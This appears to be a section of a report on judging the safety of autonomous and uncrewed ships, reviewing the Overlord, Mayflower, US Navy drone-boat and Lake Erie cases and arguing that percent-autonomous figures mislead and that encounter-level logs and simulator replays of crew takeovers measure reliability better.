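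### Overlord and "98 percent autonomous"

The US Defense Department's Overlord programme converted commercial offshore vessels and sent two of them from the Gulf of Mexico through the Panama Canal to California, each with a small crew aboard. The department reported that the *Ranger* covered about 4,700 nautical miles in 2020, 97 percent of them in autonomous mode, and that the *Nomad* covered 4,421 in 2021, 98 percent of them autonomously. The Navy took over the programme's vessels in 2022, and the *Ranger* crossed the Pacific the following year. By August 2025 the Navy had announced a new programme of uncrewed craft, the Modular Attack Surface Craft, according to The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025). Naval vessels fall outside the MASS Code, so the Navy itself decides whether to approve them.

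Two percent of the *Nomad*'s voyage is 88 miles. The Panama Canal is about 44 miles long, so if people steered the vessel through it, the canal accounts for about half of the manual distance. The percentage does not show whether the other half was routine harbour work or a few crossings in which the software was about to make a serious mistake.

The percentage of miles or hours that a ship sails autonomously can be misleading because it gives each mile or hour equal weight, while the risk is concentrated in a few minutes. Suppose a crew takes over ten times during a 20-hour coastal passage, for six minutes each time. The ship is autonomous for 95 percent of the passage. If it then sails another 180 hours across an empty ocean without a takeover, the figure for the whole voyage rises to 99.5 percent, although the software handled the difficult encounters no better.

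A percentage of time also does not show how many times the crew took over. The 31 minutes of manual control on the *Suzaku*'s outward leg could have been one long takeover or 31 one-minute takeovers. If each takeover replaced an avoiding manoeuvre, the crew handled between 1 and 22 percent of the manoeuvres on that leg. A ship at the lower end might be nearly ready for a smaller crew, while one at the upper end would need somebody on the bridge all the time.

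These figures have some use, because a ship that runs in autonomous mode for weeks must have working interfaces and software that does not crash every few hours. The long transits are weaker evidence that the machinery is reliable, because the crew could repair it. The unattended 720-hour test that Congress requires is meant to address that problem.

### Atlantic crossings without a crew

The marine research organisation ProMare worked with IBM to build the *Mayflower Autonomous Ship*, a 15-metre research vessel intended to cross from England to the United States with staff monitoring it from shore and nobody aboard to make repairs. On the first attempt, in June 2021, a part broke in the generator's exhaust system and the vessel turned back after about three days. It set out again in April 2022, but had to divert twice, first to the Azores to repair an electrical fault and later to Halifax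 in Canada because of a problem with charging the generator's starter batteries. It reached Massachusetts at the end of June.

None of these diversions happened because the navigation software chose a bad course. An engineer aboard could probably have dealt with at least one of the faults and continued the voyage. This fits the studies of unattended machinery. The software kept the vessel under control long enough to reach a port each time.

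A much smaller craft, a 1.2-metre sailing robot, has since done better. *Autonomous sailing robot completes Atlantic crossing after 127 days* (Mason, September 2026) reports that it crossed the ocean without human intervention. By the zero-failure formula, 127 days without a disabling fault support a mean time between failures of about 42 days, at 95 percent confidence. But a sailing boat of this size has no engine room and would be unlikely to hurt anyone if it hit a ship. It can also drift safely for a day, whereas a container ship near a sandbank could run aground.

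### Drone boats off California

Two accidents during US Navy tests in 2025 involved fast uncrewed boats. On 23 June, a support boat was towing an uncrewed boat made by BlackSea Technologies when the uncrewed boat's engine started and it accelerated. The support boat capsized and its captain fell into the water. Rescuers pulled him out, and he declined medical attention.

In July, a boat that appears to have been a Saronic Corsair stopped unexpectedly. While officials were trying to fix a software fault, a BlackSea boat hit it on the starboard side, flew over its deck and landed back in the water. Reuters reporter Jeans made the collision public in August, after the agency obtained videos of it.

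Reuters relied on one anonymous source with direct knowledge of the matter for the causes. According to this source, as reprinted in TRT World's *US Navy's drone fleet project, aimed to counter China, is reportedly encountering multiple obstacles*, both accidents resulted from a combination of software failures and human error. The software failures included breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and autonomy software from outside suppliers. The Maritime Executive reports that the human error in the June accident was "an inadvertent command that turned the engine on". The Navy and both manufacturers declined to comment.

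An inadvertent command shouldn't be enough to capsize a boat. A simple check could have prevented the engine from starting while the drone was under tow, or required a second command to confirm the first. The July collision also shows why stopping is a doubtful fallback. The idle boat was in the path of another that could cross a hundred metres in a few seconds. Operators of the idle boat were looking for the fault, when it was more urgent to warn or stop everything nearby. It is unclear from the public accounts why the moving boat failed to avoid a stationary object. Its sensors may have missed the idle boat, or the test may have run with collision avoidance switched off, and these explanations would call for very different remedies.

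After the July collision, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit indefinitely paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, one of the suppliers of the autonomy software. The Navy had removed the admiral in charge of its uncrewed vessels in May, before either accident, although press reports tend to mention his removal and the accidents together.

### The Lake Erie investigation

On the evening of 10 August 2024, a 45-foot pleasure boat doing about 20 knots ran over an uncrewed research craft on Lake Erie, five miles off Monroe, Michigan. The impact threw the boat's operator to the deck and injured him slightly. It also destroyed the research craft, worth about $186,000, and did about $100,000 of damage to the boat. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated and issued six recommendations on 27 October 2026, according to Boating Industry's *NTSB Calls for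 Stronger Safety Standards for Uncrewed Surface Vessels* (2026).

The research craft, a 15.7-foot SeaTrac SP-48, belonged to a NOAA laboratory. About a foot of its hull showed above the water, in three-foot waves. It was in a mode that returned it to preset points whenever it drifted more than 150 feet away. The Maritime Executive's *NTSB Calls for Better Regulation of USV Navigational Safety* reports that the pilot was supervising from home with the craft's navigation cameras switched off.

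The pleasure boat's operator had six decades of experience. His radar and his receiver for ships' identification signals were off, which the law allows on a boat of that size. Investigators concluded that he had little chance of seeing the craft in time. A boat travelling at 20 knots covers 200 metres in about 19 seconds, and an object one foot high among three-foot waves may well be invisible at that distance.

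The NTSB found that NOAA had not adequately assessed the risk of working in an area with regular traffic, and that the craft had neither adequate monitoring nor a proper lookout. No machine failed in this accident; the software held the craft in position as its operators had told it to, and nobody has reported a fault in the shore link. Measured by hours, the craft could have scored 100 percent autonomy up to the impact, because nobody was watching closely enough to intervene.

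NTSB recommended that NOAA match its monitoring to what a craft can do by itself in its current operating mode and area. A craft that holds position but cannot detect other boats needs much closer supervision than one that can detect and avoid them, even though both may be called "autonomous". NTSB also asked NOAA to test whether the operators of other vessels in the area can detect its craft, and asked the manufacturer to make the SP-48 easier to see. NTSB found no industry-wide standards for such craft in US inland and territorial waters, and called on the Coast Guard to write them.

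The causes across these cases are quite different:

| Case | Machinery | Software | Link or interface | People and organisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Suzaku*, 2022 | None reported | Crew took over; reasons unpublished | Temporary gaps in the shore link | None reported |
| *Mayflower*, 2021 and 2022 | Exhaust part; generator electrics | None behind the diversions | None behind the diversions | None reported |
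| California, June 2025 | None reported | Failures reported, no details | Breakdown between onboard and outside software | Inadvertent command |
| California, July 2025 | None reported | Fault stopped one boat | Breakdown between onboard and outside software | Human error reported, no details |
| Lake Erie, 2024 | None | None | None reported | Poor risk assessment and monitoring; craft hard to see |

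Reuters's source described the interface problems for the two California accidents together, so they may have mattered more in one than in the other.

None of the accidents involved software that misjudged which vessel should give way in a crossing, the problem most collision-avoidance research addresses. This does not show that the problem is solved, because the large ships that meet such crossings every day have crews who step in. A misjudgement on one of these ships is therefore logged as a few minutes of manual control.

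### Better measures than hours

A more useful record would list each encounter in which the ship had to act, and show whether the software handled it alone or a person took over, and why. The reason matters because a master who takes the helm when the ship is turning the wrong way reveals far more about collision avoidance than one who takes it for a planned berthing.

Developers would first have to agree on what counts as an encounter. The Nippon Foundation wrote that the *Suzaku* avoided 107 vessels and hazardous objects on its outbound voyage. Other accounts give 107 as the number of manoeuvres, from which Kuwahara inferred that the ship had avoided 400 to 500 vessels. If the crew had intervened five times, the rate would be about one intervention per 21 manoeuvres, or one per 90 vessels. Counting manoeuvres seems better, because a single turn that clears four ships is one decision.

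The number of interventions isn't enough by itself to judge reliability, since a nervous crew will take over more often than a relaxed one. Using it as a pass mark would also be dangerous. If approval required fewer than ten takeovers, the owner would have a reason to tell the crew to delay taking over, and they might wait too long.

What matters is what would have happened had nobody intervened. Investigators can estimate this by loading the situation just before each takeover into a simulator and letting the software continue. Suppose a ship has 10,000 encounters without a collision, and the crew takes over in 200 of them. The replays might turn out like this:

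| Result if nobody had intervened | Encounters |
|---|---|
| The ship passes at a safe distance | 150 |
| The ship passes too close | 40 |
| Collision | 10 |

Three-quarters of the takeovers were unnecessary. Without the crew, the ship would have had ten collisions, or one per 1,000 encounters. The earlier example of a target, one serious collision per 1,000 ship-years, allowed one per 5 million encounters. With only ten events, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 in 2,100 to 1 in 540, but even the lowest rate in that range is far above the target.

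A replay depends on guesses about what the other ship would have done. Its officer may have been about to turn away, or may have relaxed after seeing the autonomous ship change course. An analyst should therefore run each case several times, with the other ship holding its course in some runs and reacting late in others, and report the range of outcomes. The developer can check the simulator against the many encounters that nobody interrupted.

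Encounters without a takeover also need checking, because they count as successes even if the crew failed to notice a danger. Investigators can find such cases in the ship's log if it records the smallest distance to every other vessel. The log should also show how much time was left at each takeover before a collision would have become unavoidable. A crew that regularly takes over with five minutes left could perhaps do the same job from shore, but 20 seconds would be too short for that.

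The number and length of gaps in the ship's communications link, and what the ship was doing during each one, matter more than the percentage of time the link was up. Whenever somebody aboard tightens a fitting or restarts a computer, the log should record what would have stopped working if they hadn't.

Ships already in service could produce much of this evidence quickly. At the *Suzaku*'s rate of 107 manoeuvres in 20 hours, a ship would make 30,000 in about 234 days under way. Four ships that each sailed half the time would need about four months. Replays showing no failure in any of the 30,000 manoeuvres would support a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 for the ordinary traffic on those routes. It would take longer if the routes are quieter than the *Suzaku*'s, but a year or two would probably be enough.

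### What the record leaves out

Even with better measures, the four Japanese vessels would need about 75 years to accumulate the 300 collision-free ship-years that support an upper limit of 0.01 collisions per ship-year.

What can be learned from a voyage also depends on the route. The *Yara Birkeland* sails a short, familiar route, whereas the *Hokuren Maru No. 2* passes through fog and crowds of fishing boats. But a difficult route provides evidence about the software only if the software is in control at the difficult moments, and under the MEGURI2040 design, people may take over then. Replays can recover some of the missing evidence, but not from voyages on which the crew expected bad weather and never switched the system on.

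Publication is also selective. Most of the figures for successful voyages come from a charity that funds the ships, companies that sell the technology and a defence department that wants more of it. These figures may all be accurate, but a developer will publicise its good voyages rather than its bad ones. The July 2025 collision became public because somebody gave Reuters the videos. The findings on Lake Erie came out 26 months after the accident, and only because a collision with a member of the public had led to an official investigation. A near miss in which the crew took over in time would not have led to an investigation or published findings. Unlike the press, a flag administration can require the logs of every voyage, including those that ended early, before it approves a ship.
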